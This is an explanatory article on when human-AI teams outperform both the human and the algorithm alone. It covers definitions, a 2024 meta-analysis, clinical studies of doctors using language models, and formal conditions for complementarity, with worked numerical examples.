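# When human-AI teams outperform either party alone: complementarity, information the model cannot see, and unfairness in joint decisions

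## What does it mean for a human and an algorithm to be complementary?

Human-AI complementarity means that a person and an algorithm make better decisions together than either would alone. The algorithm may be a two-variable formula or a large neural network, as long as it turns data about a case into a prediction or recommendation. Doctors read scans with such systems, judges consult risk scores before setting bail, and child welfare workers see a score when a report of neglect comes in. In most of these settings, a person makes the final decision. One common argument for that arrangement is that people and algorithms make different mistakes, so each can catch some of the other's. Researchers study how often this happens. They also study who benefits, because an average improvement can hide worse decisions for some of the people affected.

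The comparison needs a common yardstick. *Loss* is a number that measures how wrong a decision is, and lower is better. For a yes-or-no diagnosis the loss can be 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, which makes the average loss an error rate. For a price forecast it can be the distance between the forecast and the price. A human and an algorithm that together produce one decision form a *team*, and what they produce is the *joint decision*. Write H for the human's average loss when working alone, A for the algorithm's, and T for the team's, all on the same cases. The two are complementary when

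T < min(H, A),

that is, when the team's loss is strictly lower than the smaller of the other two. Some authors call this synergy.

Suppose a doctor working alone gets 70% of diagnoses right, an algorithm gets 80% right, and the doctor with the algorithm's advice gets 77% right. A study that compared only doctors with and without advice would report a success, because the advice improved the doctor's accuracy. But the team is wrong in 23% of cases, and the algorithm alone is wrong in 20%. If only accuracy mattered, a hospital with these figures should let the algorithm decide alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) uses the term *human augmentation* for a team that outperforms the unaided human, whether or not it also outperforms the machine.

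The numbers are invented but plausible. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, report a study in which 12 radiologists classified knee lesions on MRI scans, first alone and then with a simulated AI system. The radiologists alone were right 76% of the time, the system 80%, and the radiologists with the system 77%.

The word "human" can also mislead, because H is usually an average over many people. Suppose an algorithm is right 75% of the time, and two people score 90% and 50% alone. The stronger person ignores the algorithm's advice and stays at 90%, while the weaker one copies it and rises to 75%. The teams average 82.5%, which beats both the algorithm and the human average of 70%, although neither team beats its better member. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) therefore separates complementarity in a population from complementarity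 in an individual, and treats the population kind, when it arises this way, as a selection effect. An employer may still be happy with the higher average.

### From Meehl to the present definition

The comparison is older than machine learning. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a book on whether trained clinicians or simple formulas better predict people's outcomes. According to the extracts in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, he counted 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strict the inclusion criteria are, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the clinician or better. Nearly all of the studies concerned success in school or training, repeat offending, or recovery from psychosis, and Meehl thought it was too early to generalise broadly.

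One study in the book already shows the problem of the 77% doctor. Melton had 14 counsellors forecast the first-year grades of 543 college freshmen and compared their forecasts with those of a formula that used only a test score and high-school rank. The counsellors had both of those numbers, further test results, a personal questionnaire and an interview of up to an hour with the student. The formula's average error was smaller. Even counsellors who knew the formula's forecast before making their own tended to do worse than the formula, though the difference was of borderline statistical significance. Poor forecasters matched the good ones when they had the formula's table. The table therefore augmented the weak counsellors, but there was no sign of complementarity.

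Meehl thought clinicians could still have something to add. He imagined a sociologist whose equation gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. If the family doctor then mentions that the professor has just broken a leg, nobody should stick with the equation. The broken leg is an *unobservable*, a fact that affects the outcome but is not among the model's inputs. Because the doctor knows about it, it is also the doctor's *private information*.

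Campagner and colleagues express the "broken leg" case in terms of probabilities. For a human and an algorithm to be complementary, there must be some chance that the human detects a disease the algorithm misses, and some chance that the human correctly clears a healthy patient the algorithm flags. This condition is weak because it requires only that such cases exist. A person who overrules the algorithm whenever a case looks special will sometimes be wrong to do so, and the result depends on whether correct or mistaken overrides are more common.

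A human-AI team achieves *complementary performance* when it is more accurate than both the human and the AI working alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) proposed this definition, now in general use, in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* They had re-examined research on explanations, the displays meant to show users why a model recommended something. Many papers had reported that explanations made people more accurate, but in every study for which Bansal and colleagues could tabulate scores for the human, the AI and the team, the AI alone had beaten the team. People trying to spot deceptive reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with help from a model that scored 87.0%. In a house-price task, people's average error fell from $331,000 to $232,000 with help from a model whose own error was $200,000. These studies had measured augmentation, the improvement over people working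 alone, which is an easier target than complementary performance.

### Potential and effect

A yes-or-no verdict on complementarity doesn't show how much a team could have gained or where the gain would have come from. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, begin with why two deciders differ. A human and an algorithm can reach different decisions because they take in different information or process it differently.

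Hemmer and colleagues call a difference in inputs *information asymmetry*. A radiologist can talk to the patient and read the medical record, while an imaging model has only the pixels. The model can also have the extra information, as when a driving assistance system uses laser measurements that the driver doesn't have. *Capability asymmetry* can exist even when the inputs are identical. People can learn from few examples and have a working understanding of the physical and social world, whereas a trained model can detect variations in the data too small for a person to notice. An advantage of one kind can cancel an advantage of the other, so a radiologist with better information may still perform worse than a model that uses its inputs better. Hemmer and colleagues tested each source in a separate experiment, one on house prices and one on image classification.

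They then separate what a team could gain from what it does gain. *Complementarity potential* is the gap in loss between the better member and perfect decisions. Perfect decisions have zero loss, so the potential is min(H, A). The *complementarity effect* is the part of this potential that the team realises, min(H, A) − T. Complementarity holds exactly when this effect is positive.

Both quantities split in two. The *inherent* part covers what the team can gain when, on each case, the member with the better answer prevails. The *collaborative* part covers gains beyond that, where the joint decision is better than either member's own. Let *h*, *a* and *t* be the losses of human, algorithm and team on a single case, and suppose that the algorithm is the better member on average (if the human is, swap *h* and *a*). For each case:

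- inherent potential = max(0, *a* − *h*)
- collaborative potential = min(*h*, *a*)
- inherent effect = max(0, *a* − max(*h*, *t*))
- collaborative effect = (*a* − *t*) − inherent effect

The totals are averages over all cases. The last two lines condense the scenarios that Hemmer and colleagues use to set out the two effects.

An invented example illustrates the formulas. A doctor and an algorithm each forecast how many days four patients will stay in hospital, and the doctor then chooses a joint forecast for each patient. The loss is the error in days, shown in brackets after each forecast.

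| Patient | Actual stay | Doctor | Algorithm | Team | Potential: inherent / collaborative | Effect: inherent / collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 (1) | 4 (6) | 7 (3) | 5 / 1 | 3 / 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 (2) | 12 (4) | 9 (1) | 2 / 2 | 2 / 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 (1) | 7 (2) | 8 (3) | 1 / 1 | 0 / −1 |
| 4 | 6 | 22 (16) | 10 (4) | 11 (5) | 0 / 4 | 0 / −1 |
| Average loss | | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 / 2 | 1.25 / −0.25 |

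With patient 1, the doctor knows that nobody at home can look after the patient, but the team moves only part of the way from the algorithm's forecast to the doctor's, realising 3 of the 5 days of inherent potential. With patient 2, the two forecasts err in opposite directions, and their midpoint is more accurate than either. With patient 3, the doctor takes the algorithm's higher number as a reason for caution and settles on a forecast that is higher still and less accurate than either original. With patient 4, the doctor is far off and moves the algorithm's decent forecast slightly in the wrong direction.

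The team's average loss is 3 days, compared with 4 and 5 for the two parties alone, so the pair is complementary, with an effect of 1 day out of a potential of 4. The whole gain came from the doctor's better forecasts for patients 1 and 2. The collaborative part of the effect was slightly negative, which can't be seen from the label "complementary" alone.

The same formulas can be applied to Campagner and colleagues' counts for the knee scans. The system was wrong in 306 of 1,548 readings. The radiologists' first judgement was right in 223 of those, and they kept the right answer in 202. In another 284 readings the system was right and the radiologists were wrong at first, and they switched to the right answer in only 46. This gives an inherent effect of 202 errors avoided and a collaborative effect of minus 248. Together, that is 46 more errors than the system would have made alone.

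Most of the minus 248 comes from radiologists who stuck with a wrong first reading. How far a person follows the algorithm is usually called *reliance*. Rejecting right advice is *under-reliance*, and following wrong advice is *over-reliance*. Under-reliance did far more damage in this study, where radiologists gave up a right answer for the system's wrong one in only 21 readings.

"Potential" measures the distance to perfection, including errors that nobody could avoid. If a patient catches an infection on day three that no doctor or model could have foreseen, the formula still counts the resulting error as potential. A team that realises a quarter of its potential may therefore be close to the best that anyone could do.

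### Ways to make one decision out of two

In the most common arrangement, the algorithm gives advice and a human decides, as the radiologists did. Under *deferral*, a rule assigns each case to either the algorithm or a human to decide alone. In *mechanical combination*, a formula combines their judgements, for example by taking a weighted average. The inequality T < min(H, A) applies unchanged to all three arrangements.

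The choice matters more under a stricter benchmark. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, averages the smaller of the two members' losses on each case and requires the team to do better than that average. In the hospital example, the benchmark drops from 4 days to 2, so the team fails with a loss of 3. The new benchmark equals the collaborative potential. Ferrario proves that a team that always adopts one member's answer can never beat this benchmark, because even perfect choices would only match it. This rules out deferral, but averaging two forecasts can succeed, as it did for patient 2. For yes-or-no outcomes, even averaging fails under the usual measures of loss, because a probability between the two members' probabilities is never closer to the truth than the better of them.

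Ferrario concludes that, if this is the right benchmark, much research on complementarity may need rethinking. The benchmark seems too strict for most practical purposes. A hospital can choose between its doctors, its software and a team of both, but it cannot know in advance whether the doctor or the software will be right about each patient. A team that does worse than an oracle with that knowledge may still be the best option available. Comparing the team's average performance with that of the doctors alone and the software alone matches the hospital's actual choice.

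### The objection that complementarity is only a score

Some critics doubt that comparing averages is worth much either. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) collects their objections and then responds to them. Checking whether T < min(H, A) requires knowing the right answers, so a doctor can't use the test while treating a patient. The test doesn't show why the team did better, so it gives little guidance on whether the team will do better again after the next software update. It is also purely relative. A pair that errs 60% of the time passes if each member alone errs 65% of the time. And it treats a tiny gain that takes an hour of expert time the same as a large gain that requires nothing extra.

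Ferrario and colleagues respond by giving complementarity a smaller role, as one piece of evidence that a decision process is reliable. They draw on *computational reliabilism*, the view in the theory of knowledge that a person may accept the output of a computational process if it is reliable, meaning that it usually gets adequate results in the kind of case at hand. They treat the human, the algorithm and the procedure for consulting the algorithm as a single process. A record of past complementarity is then weighed with other evidence of that process's reliability, such as outside validation, staff training and error monitoring.

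On this view, a team can be reliable without being complementary. A doctor who defers to a perfect algorithm is part of a very reliable process, even though no team can beat that algorithm. Complementary teams can also be unreliable, as the pair with the 60% error rate shows. But complementarity gives a patient or regulator who cannot check an individual decision some reason to accept it.

Ferrario and colleagues calculate the net gain from working together as Δ − λc, where Δ is the gain, min(H, A) − T, c is the cost of the interaction, and λ is the smallest improvement per unit of cost that the institution considers worthwhile. Suppose the doctor in the hospital example spends 10 extra minutes per patient and the accuracy gain is 1 day. If the hospital requires at least 0.05 days per minute, the net gain is half a day. If it requires 0.15, the net gain is minus half a day, and the hospital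 should drop the procedure even though the pair is complementary. Ferrario and colleagues describe a forensic laboratory in roughly this position. Its examiner and its speaker-recognition software nearly always agree, and every additional check must be defended under cross-examination in court, so the small gain in accuracy may not be worth the backlog.

The reply has several limits. Last year's record supports trust in this year's process only if the model and the people using it have changed little, and Ferrario and colleagues accept that updates weaken the evidence. The formula also doesn't determine what λ should be, so two hospitals with identical records can reasonably reach opposite verdicts. The complaint about missing reasons still holds, since a track record can justify reliance on a team without explaining how the team succeeds. Ferrario and colleagues also ask for results broken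 down by group, because a team can be complementary over a whole dataset and still do worse than the algorithm or the human alone for some of the people in it.

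## How often do human-AI teams beat both the human and the AI?

In the largest collection of experiments so far, human-AI teams beat both the human and the AI less than half the time. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, teams did better than people working alone but worse than the better member alone. Some newer studies with stronger models found complementarity, where the team beats both members, and others found only augmentation, where the team beats the human but not the AI.

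### The 2024 meta-analysis

A meta-analysis combines many studies into one estimate and gives more weight to the more precise ones. For theirs, Vaccaro and colleagues searched three databases for papers published between 1 January 2020 and 30 June 2023. To qualify, a paper had to be in English, describe an original experiment, and report the performance of the human alone, the AI alone and the two together, with enough detail to work out how much scores varied. The search returned 5,126 papers, of which 74 qualified. These contained 106 experiments, many of which tested several versions of a system or scored several outcomes, which gave 370 results in total.

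Those results came in different units, such as percentage correct, size of error and quality ratings. To compare them, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each one to *Hedges' g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread), with a correction for small samples. A positive g means the team did better than whatever it is being compared with. If the better member of a team gets 80% of cases right and the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, a g of −0.23 means the team gets 77.7% right. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

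On average, human-AI teams performed worse than their better member alone (pooled g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). They performed better than humans alone (g = 0.64, 0.53 to 0.74) and better than their weaker member (g = 1.14). The typical team therefore performed between its two members, closer to the stronger one.

The paper's supplement lists 315 results for decision tasks scored by accuracy, and the team beat both the human and the AI in 140 of them (44%). In another 25, it beat the AI but not the human. The 44% is not the chance that a newly formed team will succeed, because it includes gains small enough to be luck and some experiments contributed several results. That chance depends heavily on the setting. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that about 98% of the variation between results came from something other than sampling error.

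### Which teams gained and which lost

The table gives the main breakdowns. Every g in it compares the team with its better member.

| Results included | Number | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| AI better than human alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Human better than AI alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.65 |
| Deciding | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
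| Creating | 34 | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Published 2020 | 68 | −0.56 | −0.90 to −0.21 |
| Published 2021 | 107 | −0.47 | −0.76 to −0.18 |
| Published 2022 | 130 | 0.01 | −0.39 to 0.42 |
| Published 2023 | 65 | 0.11 | −0.21 to 0.44 |

Team results differed most by whether the human or the AI performed better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, who used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. People alone were right 55% of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, compared with 73% for the AI and 69% for the team. People alone were right 81% of the time when classifying photographs of birds, compared with 73% for the AI and 90% for the team.

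Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but part of the pattern could also arise from people ignoring the AI. In over 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. If people ignored that output, the team would perform exactly as well as the human alone, which counts as a tie when the human is better than the AI and as a loss when the AI is better. This could produce the losses in the table but not the gains, since going from 81% to 90% on birds requires people to take the AI's advice in the right cases.

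The other large difference is between deciding tasks, such as choosing among options or giving a number, and creating tasks, which involve producing open-ended work such as text. Teams showed a loss on deciding tasks and a gain on creating tasks. The gain is based on 34 results and could be zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues think creative work is easier to divide naturally, because a person can supply the idea and leave the routine filling-in to the AI.

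Only three experiments tested a planned split of the work, and their four results have an average g of 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87. In one, physical therapists corrected the AI's reading of particular features of a patient's movement, and the AI then made the assessment. The team was right 93% of the time, compared with 75% for therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. In another, summaries that an AI drafted and people edited scored 5.5 out of 7, below the 5.8 for summaries that people wrote unaided.

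Much more research had gone into showing users the AI's confidence or an explanation of its advice. Neither made a detectable difference. The pooled g was −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without them.

### The referees' objections

Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* contains the referees' reports on the meta-analysis and the authors' replies. The first manuscript reviewed 25 papers and included the authors' own experiments on writing web pages with GPT-3, an early language model. After the first round of review, the authors dropped those experiments and extended the review to 74 papers.

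One referee thought average performance was the wrong measure, because hospitals and courts keep people involved to guard against rare, severe mistakes, and a comparison of averages can miss that benefit. Suppose an AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 scans, 5 of them missed cancers, while a team makes 60 errors but misses only 1 cancer. The AI has the lower error rate, but if a missed cancer counts as 100 ordinary errors, the AI's weighted total is 545 and the team's is 159. The authors agreed that such cases matter. They pointed to their separate result for augmentation, which suits settings where law or safety rules out full automation, and recommended that future studies weight errors by severity. Their reply is reasonable but leaves the question open, because most of the 370 results don't record which errors the teams prevented.

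Another referee objected to the label "weak synergy", which the manuscript had used for teams that beat the human alone. By that standard, using a search engine or a word processor would also count as weak synergy. The authors changed the label to "human augmentation".

Using the better member as the baseline also biases the comparison slightly against teams whose members are evenly matched. Researchers identify the better member from the same noisy scores they then compare with the team's, and the higher of two noisy scores tends to overstate that member's true performance.

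The choice of tasks matters more. The referee who raised rare errors also suspected that researchers favour tasks on which AI does well, so that teams rarely have much to add. The authors answered with a list of papers that had found complementarity, but they conceded in the article that laboratory tasks may not resemble practice. The AI was the better member in 249 of the 370 results, about two thirds. If the sample had been split evenly between teams with a better AI and teams with a better human, a simple average of −0.54 and 0.46 would give −0.04, or practically nothing. The headline figure of −0.23 therefore partly reflects which tasks researchers chose between 2020 and 2023.

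Publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish successes more often than failures, is less of a threat to the main result. It would normally favour studies in which teams did well, so it can't easily explain an average loss. Vaccaro and colleagues also checked whether imprecise studies reported unusually large effects, a common sign of such bias. They found no sign of it when comparing teams with their better member, but they did when comparing teams with humans alone, so the figure of 0.64 for augmentation may be too high. They didn't adjust it because correction methods can overcorrect, and a referee supported that choice.

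All of the experiments were also in print by mid-2023, so they predate today's language models. In 65 of the 370 results, the "AI" was a simulation run by the researchers. Average results improved from −0.56 for papers published in 2020 to about zero for those from 2022 and 2023. Vaccaro and colleagues call this a possible sign of progress, though slow compared with the progress of AI itself.

### Clinicians with language models

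Some of the most useful newer evidence comes from medicine, where several studies of doctors using language models also scored the model alone. In a 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with conventional resources only, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional-resources group, and so also did far better than the physicians who used it.

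One possible explanation was that the physicians didn't know how to question the model, so Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, built the consultation into the procedure. They tested 70 clinicians with a customised version of GPT-4, using the same cases and scoring scheme. The system made its own assessment, compared it with the clinician's, and listed where they agreed and disagreed. Some clinicians saw the AI's opinion before forming their own, and the others had to give their answer first.

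Clinicians scored 75% before they had any help from the AI, 85% when the AI went first, and 82% when it went second. The AI alone scored 87% according to the paper's results section and 90% according to its abstract. Both team arrangements did considerably better than unaided clinicians, but neither showed complementarity. The difference between the teams and the AI was not statistically significant, but the AI's score came from only 30 answers, so a modest gap could easily have gone undetected. Most of the gap between the teams and the AI in the earlier trial had disappeared. The redesigned procedure may be the reason, although the participants and the version of the model had also changed.

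Everett and colleagues also noticed a flaw in the version where the clinician went first. They had instructed the AI to analyse the case before considering the clinician's answer, but the transcripts suggested that the answer influenced its analysis anyway, which would make the AI less likely to correct the clinician's mistakes.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (August 2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues asked 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries to answer 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw the answer of a system that looks up and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and could then change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved and only one got worse.

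The paper's headline comparison doesn't include the system's accuracy alone, but its counts imply that the system was right in 644 of 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The physicians' final answers were right in 608. In 171 decisions, the physician was wrong at first and the system was right. The physicians switched to the right answer in 110 of these and stayed wrong in 61. In another 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the system was wrong, and the physicians kept their right answer in 31. They also abandoned 6 right answers that the system shared. Overall, they avoided 31 of the system's errors but added 67 of their own, so the team made 36 more errors than the system would have made alone. As with the knee scans in Campagner and colleagues' study, sticking with a wrong first answer caused more errors than following bad advice.

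More trust in the system would not necessarily have helped the physicians. Their behaviour varied with whether they thought a citation supported the system's answer. When they needed the system's correct advice, they adopted it in 34% of cases if they saw no support and 77% if they saw support. But they also resisted wrong advice less often when they saw support, in 35% of cases rather than 92%. Chanda and colleagues did not randomise the citations, so the figures can't show that the citations caused these differences, but they suggest that a display designed to raise trust would fix some errors and create others.

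*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of clinicians working with language models. In studies that tested clinicians alone, the AI alone and the two together, the team did not consistently beat the AI alone, though the paper describes the evidence as preliminary and highly uncertain. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports an experiment in which 227 radiologists were, on average, no more accurate with help from an imaging model than without it.

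### What a trial without an AI-alone arm can prove

The strongest evidence that AI helps in real clinical work comes from a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women, though the trial can't settle the question of complementarity. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reported the full results. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% when two radiologists read the scans without AI. False alarms did not increase, and interim results had shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload.

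The trial measured the performance of radiologists with the software (T) and without it (H), but not of the software alone (A), so we can't tell from the published comparison whether the two were complementary. They were if the software alone would have found 75% of the cancers at the same rate of false alarms, but if it would have found 85%, it would have done better without the radiologists. Vaccaro and colleagues' inclusion rule would have excluded the trial because it didn't measure A, despite its size and its real patients.

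The lack of a software-only arm matters little to a screening programme choosing between these two ways of reading scans. Few programmes would let software clear women with no radiologist involved, and the trial shows which of the realistic options finds more cancers. The missing arm does matter when someone cites the trial as proof that radiologists add something the software lacks. Researchers could partly fill this gap, without putting anyone at risk, by scoring the software's own output on the same scans at a threshold that gives the same number of false alarms.

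### Two studies in which teams beat both members

In a study led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) found complementarity on a large scale in mixed groups of doctors and language models. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* used 2,133 written cases from an online platform where physicians practise diagnosis, and 40,762 responses that physicians had already given. The researchers gave the same cases to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each for its five most likely diagnoses in order.

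A formula in this study combined the doctors' and models' separate lists of diagnoses, and no doctor saw a model's answer. The formula gave a diagnosis one point for first place on a list, half a point for second, a third for third and so on, and multiplied the points by a weight for the source's past accuracy. Suppose a model with weight 1 ranks pneumonia first and a blood clot in the lung second, while a physician with weight 0.8 names only the clot. Pneumonia gets 1 point and the clot gets 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3, so the physician's answer moves the model's second choice to the top, even though the physician has been less accurate than the model.

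Four of the five models beat the average physician, but adding a single physician improved every model's results, and a physician paired with one model did better than either alone. Zöller and colleagues attribute this to physicians and models making different mistakes. Depending on the model, the list of diagnoses left out the right one in 34% to 54% of cases. Individual physicians named it in 30% to 38% of those missed cases, most often as their first choice. The models' answers were more similar to each other than to the physicians' answers, especially when the models were wrong, so a second model was less likely than a physician to catch a model's error.

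This is the opposite of the usual pattern in the meta-analysis, where teams tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was the better member. The most likely reason is the difference in who made the final decision. A formula with weights learned from earlier cases can limit the weaker party's influence, whereas a doctor who trusts a wrong first impression can completely overrule a good model. The physicians' knowledge was useful in both settings, but it did less harm when a formula determined how much weight it received.

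It is uncertain how far the result carries over to a clinic. The platform's editors may favour instructive cases over the common, easy ones doctors mostly see, so Zöller and colleagues regard the gains they measured as an upper bound. The five models are also several generations old. The best of them gained least from a physician's help, so a current model would probably gain even less.

In the second study, people interacted with the AI and made the final decisions themselves. The experiment in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* had 69 participants, who played a classroom game in which they managed the stock of a single product and decided how much to order each period. Their score was their profit as a share of what they would have earned by meeting all demand with nothing left over.

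People who saw only the recommendation of a conventional stock-control formula averaged 0.466. A language model that saw the same recommendation and could override it averaged 0.482. People who saw both the formula's and the model's recommendations, along with the model's reasoning, and then placed the order themselves averaged 0.534. That is about 10% higher than 0.484, the result of taking the better of the two baselines for each of the three products.

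The "human alone" in this comparison therefore had a formula. If the formula helped, it probably made the human harder for the team to beat, but the experiment had no group without it. The study also used small, fast language models such as Gemini 3 Flash, and a stronger model might have been harder to beat.

A gain in the averages could still come from the selection effect described earlier, with weak players copying the model and strong ones ignoring it. Nobody played the same product both with and without the model, so the researchers could not measure individual gains directly, but they could calculate the minimum share of people who gained. For example, if neither their solo score nor the model's would exceed 0.5 for 70% of people, but only 30% score 0.5 or less when working with the model, then at least 40% must do better with the model than either would alone. The real scores give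 minimums of 60%, 30% and 36% for the three products. These estimates are rough, with the lowest confidence interval starting at 12%, but selection alone can't explain them.

The orders show some of what people contributed. In one game, shipments sometimes vanished, but the formula kept counting them as stock on its way. The language model didn't always detect this, and participants corrected for it by ordering more. When the product was a blazer, they ordered less than the model in summer and more as autumn approached. They needed control over the orders to use what they noticed. When the model placed the orders and participants could only send it written guidance every four periods, the average fell to 0.464, slightly below the model's result on its own.

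## Under what conditions can a team beat both of its members?

Except with numerical forecasts whose errors cancel out, a team can beat both of its members only if each is better than the other on some cases and the joint decision leans towards the better one often enough. The second condition is harder to meet, because nobody knows in advance who is right about a given case. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, worked out how strongly the joint decision has to lean towards the better member.

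They divide all cases into *case types*. The human has a single level of loss on each type, and so does the algorithm. Two types might differ in the stage of a disease, the quality of the data or the kind of patient. Neither member has to know which type a case belongs to. The share of cases that belong to type i is pᵢ, and the losses of the human, the algorithm and the team on that type are hᵢ, aᵢ and tᵢ. The overall losses H, A and T are averages over the types, weighted by pᵢ. For example, H = Σ pᵢhᵢ.

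Donahue and colleagues make two assumptions. The first is that the team's loss on a type of case depends only on its members' losses on that type. If a doctor errs in 3% of cases and an algorithm in 5% on each of two types, the team must have the same error rate on both. The second assumption, which matters more, is that the team's loss on each type is never lower than the better member's or higher than the worse member's. If the doctor errs in 4% of cases of one type and the algorithm in 6%, the team's error rate can't be as low as 3%.

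A team that never beats its better member on any single case type can still have a better average than both members across all case types. This can happen when each member does badly on the case types where the other is best. Similarly, a decathlete can win the decathlon by coming second in every event if the winners of the single events do badly in the others. Complementarity is ruled out only within a case type.

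Given the two assumptions, a *weight on the human*, wᵢ, between 0 and 1, describes everything the team does on a case type:

tᵢ = wᵢhᵢ + (1 − wᵢ)aᵢ.

The team does as well as the human alone when the weight is 1, and as well as the algorithm alone when it is 0. The weight can represent how often the team uses the human's answer. For example, a doctor who keeps their own diagnosis in three out of four cases, whatever the algorithm's answer, has a weight of 0.75. The weight may vary by case type, and the results below depend on whether it does.

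### When complementarity is impossible

Suppose that the algorithm has the lower average loss, as it often does, so that the team has to beat the algorithm. Subtracting A from T gives

T − A = Σ pᵢwᵢ(hᵢ − aᵢ).

Each term in the sum is the frequency of a case type, multiplied by the weight the team gives the human on those cases and by how much greater the human's loss is than the model's. A term is therefore negative where the human does better than the model, and relying on the human in those cases reduces the team's loss. The team can beat both of its members only if the whole sum is negative.

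If the algorithm is at least as good as the human on every case type, no term is negative, and the team can't beat the algorithm. Likewise, the team can't beat a human who is at least as good as the algorithm on every type. If each member's loss is constant across case types, one member is at least as good as the other on all of them, so the team can't beat that member.

A constant weight fails for a different reason. If w is the same on every type, the team's average loss is wH + (1 − w)A, which lies between H and A. A doctor who follows the algorithm on a random half of patients therefore can't beat both, however different the two members' strengths are. Donahue and colleagues extend this result to every *convex* combining function, meaning one where the team loss at the average of two pairs of member losses is never higher than the average of the team losses at each pair. One example is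 the function that always returns the worse member's loss. Always following the better member is not convex, and it is the best any team can do under the two assumptions.

How much these results rule out depends on how finely the cases are divided. Suppose an algorithm errs on 10% of chest scans and a radiologist on 20%, but the radiologist is right about half of the scans that the algorithm gets wrong. A team that always picked the right answer when either member had it would err on only 5%. If all chest scans count as one type, the results seem to rule out such a team, because the algorithm is better on that type. Splitting the scans by who gets them right removes the contradiction, because the radiologist is then better on one of the new types. A team may therefore still beat both of its members even if the algorithm has the lower error rate in every category that a hospital tracks.

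Donahue and colleagues' impossibility results have a more basic limit, which is that their second assumption can fail for numerical forecasts. That assumption forbids the team's loss from falling below both members' losses. Suppose that a doctor and an algorithm forecast lengths of stay, and that each is equally likely to be two days too high or two days too low, independently of the other. Each has an average squared error of 4. The midpoint of their forecasts is exactly right half the time and two days off the other half, so its average squared error is 2. A constant weight of one half on the *forecasts* beats both members. Ferrario derives the best fixed weight for squared error and finds that mixing helps when the human tends to differ from the algorithm in the direction of the truth. The impossibility results are therefore safest for yes-or-no decisions, where there is no midpoint between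 a right answer and a wrong one.

### How much the weight has to vary

The formula for T − A can be rearranged into a condition that shows what a team needs. For each case type, define

dᵢ = (aᵢ − A) − (hᵢ − H).

This is the algorithm's *relative weakness*. It is positive where the algorithm's loss rises further above its own average than the human's loss does. Since hᵢ − aᵢ = (H − A) − dᵢ, substitution gives

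T − A = (H − A) · w̄ − Σ pᵢwᵢdᵢ,

where w̄ is the average weight on the human. The relative weaknesses average out to zero over all cases, so the last sum is the *covariance* of w and d, a measure of how far the weight on the human rises and falls together with the algorithm's relative weakness. The team is complementary exactly when

(H − A) · w̄ < Cov(w, d).

The left side is the harm from relying on the weaker member at all. It grows with the gap in average loss and with how much the team relies on that member. The right side is the gain from relying on that member in the right cases. Unlike the results on constant weights and convex functions, this condition requires only the second assumption, so it also applies when people treat two case types differently for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

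Donahue and colleagues illustrate the condition with doctors who grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. On average, the doctors are off by 0.75 grades and the algorithm by 0.5. Patient records come in two equally common types. Each cell in the table gives the value for type 1, then type 2.

| | Doctor's loss | Algorithm's loss | Weight on the doctor | Team's loss | Team's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
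| Scenario 1 | 1.00 / 0.50 | 0.35 / 0.65 | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.94 / 0.64 | 0.785 |
| Scenario 2 | 1.00 / 0.50 | 0.35 / 0.65 | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.51 / 0.54 | 0.525 |
| Scenario 3 | 1.15 / 0.35 | 0.20 / 0.80 | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.44 / 0.46 | 0.450 |

The average weight is 0.5 in every scenario, so the left side is always 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. In Scenario 2, the algorithm's loss on type 1 is 0.15 below its average and the doctor's is 0.25 above, which gives a relative weakness of −0.40. On type 2 it is +0.40. The covariance is ½ × 0.25 × (−0.40) + ½ × 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.10. This is 0.025 less than the left side, so the team's loss is 0.025 higher than the algorithm's, at 0.525.

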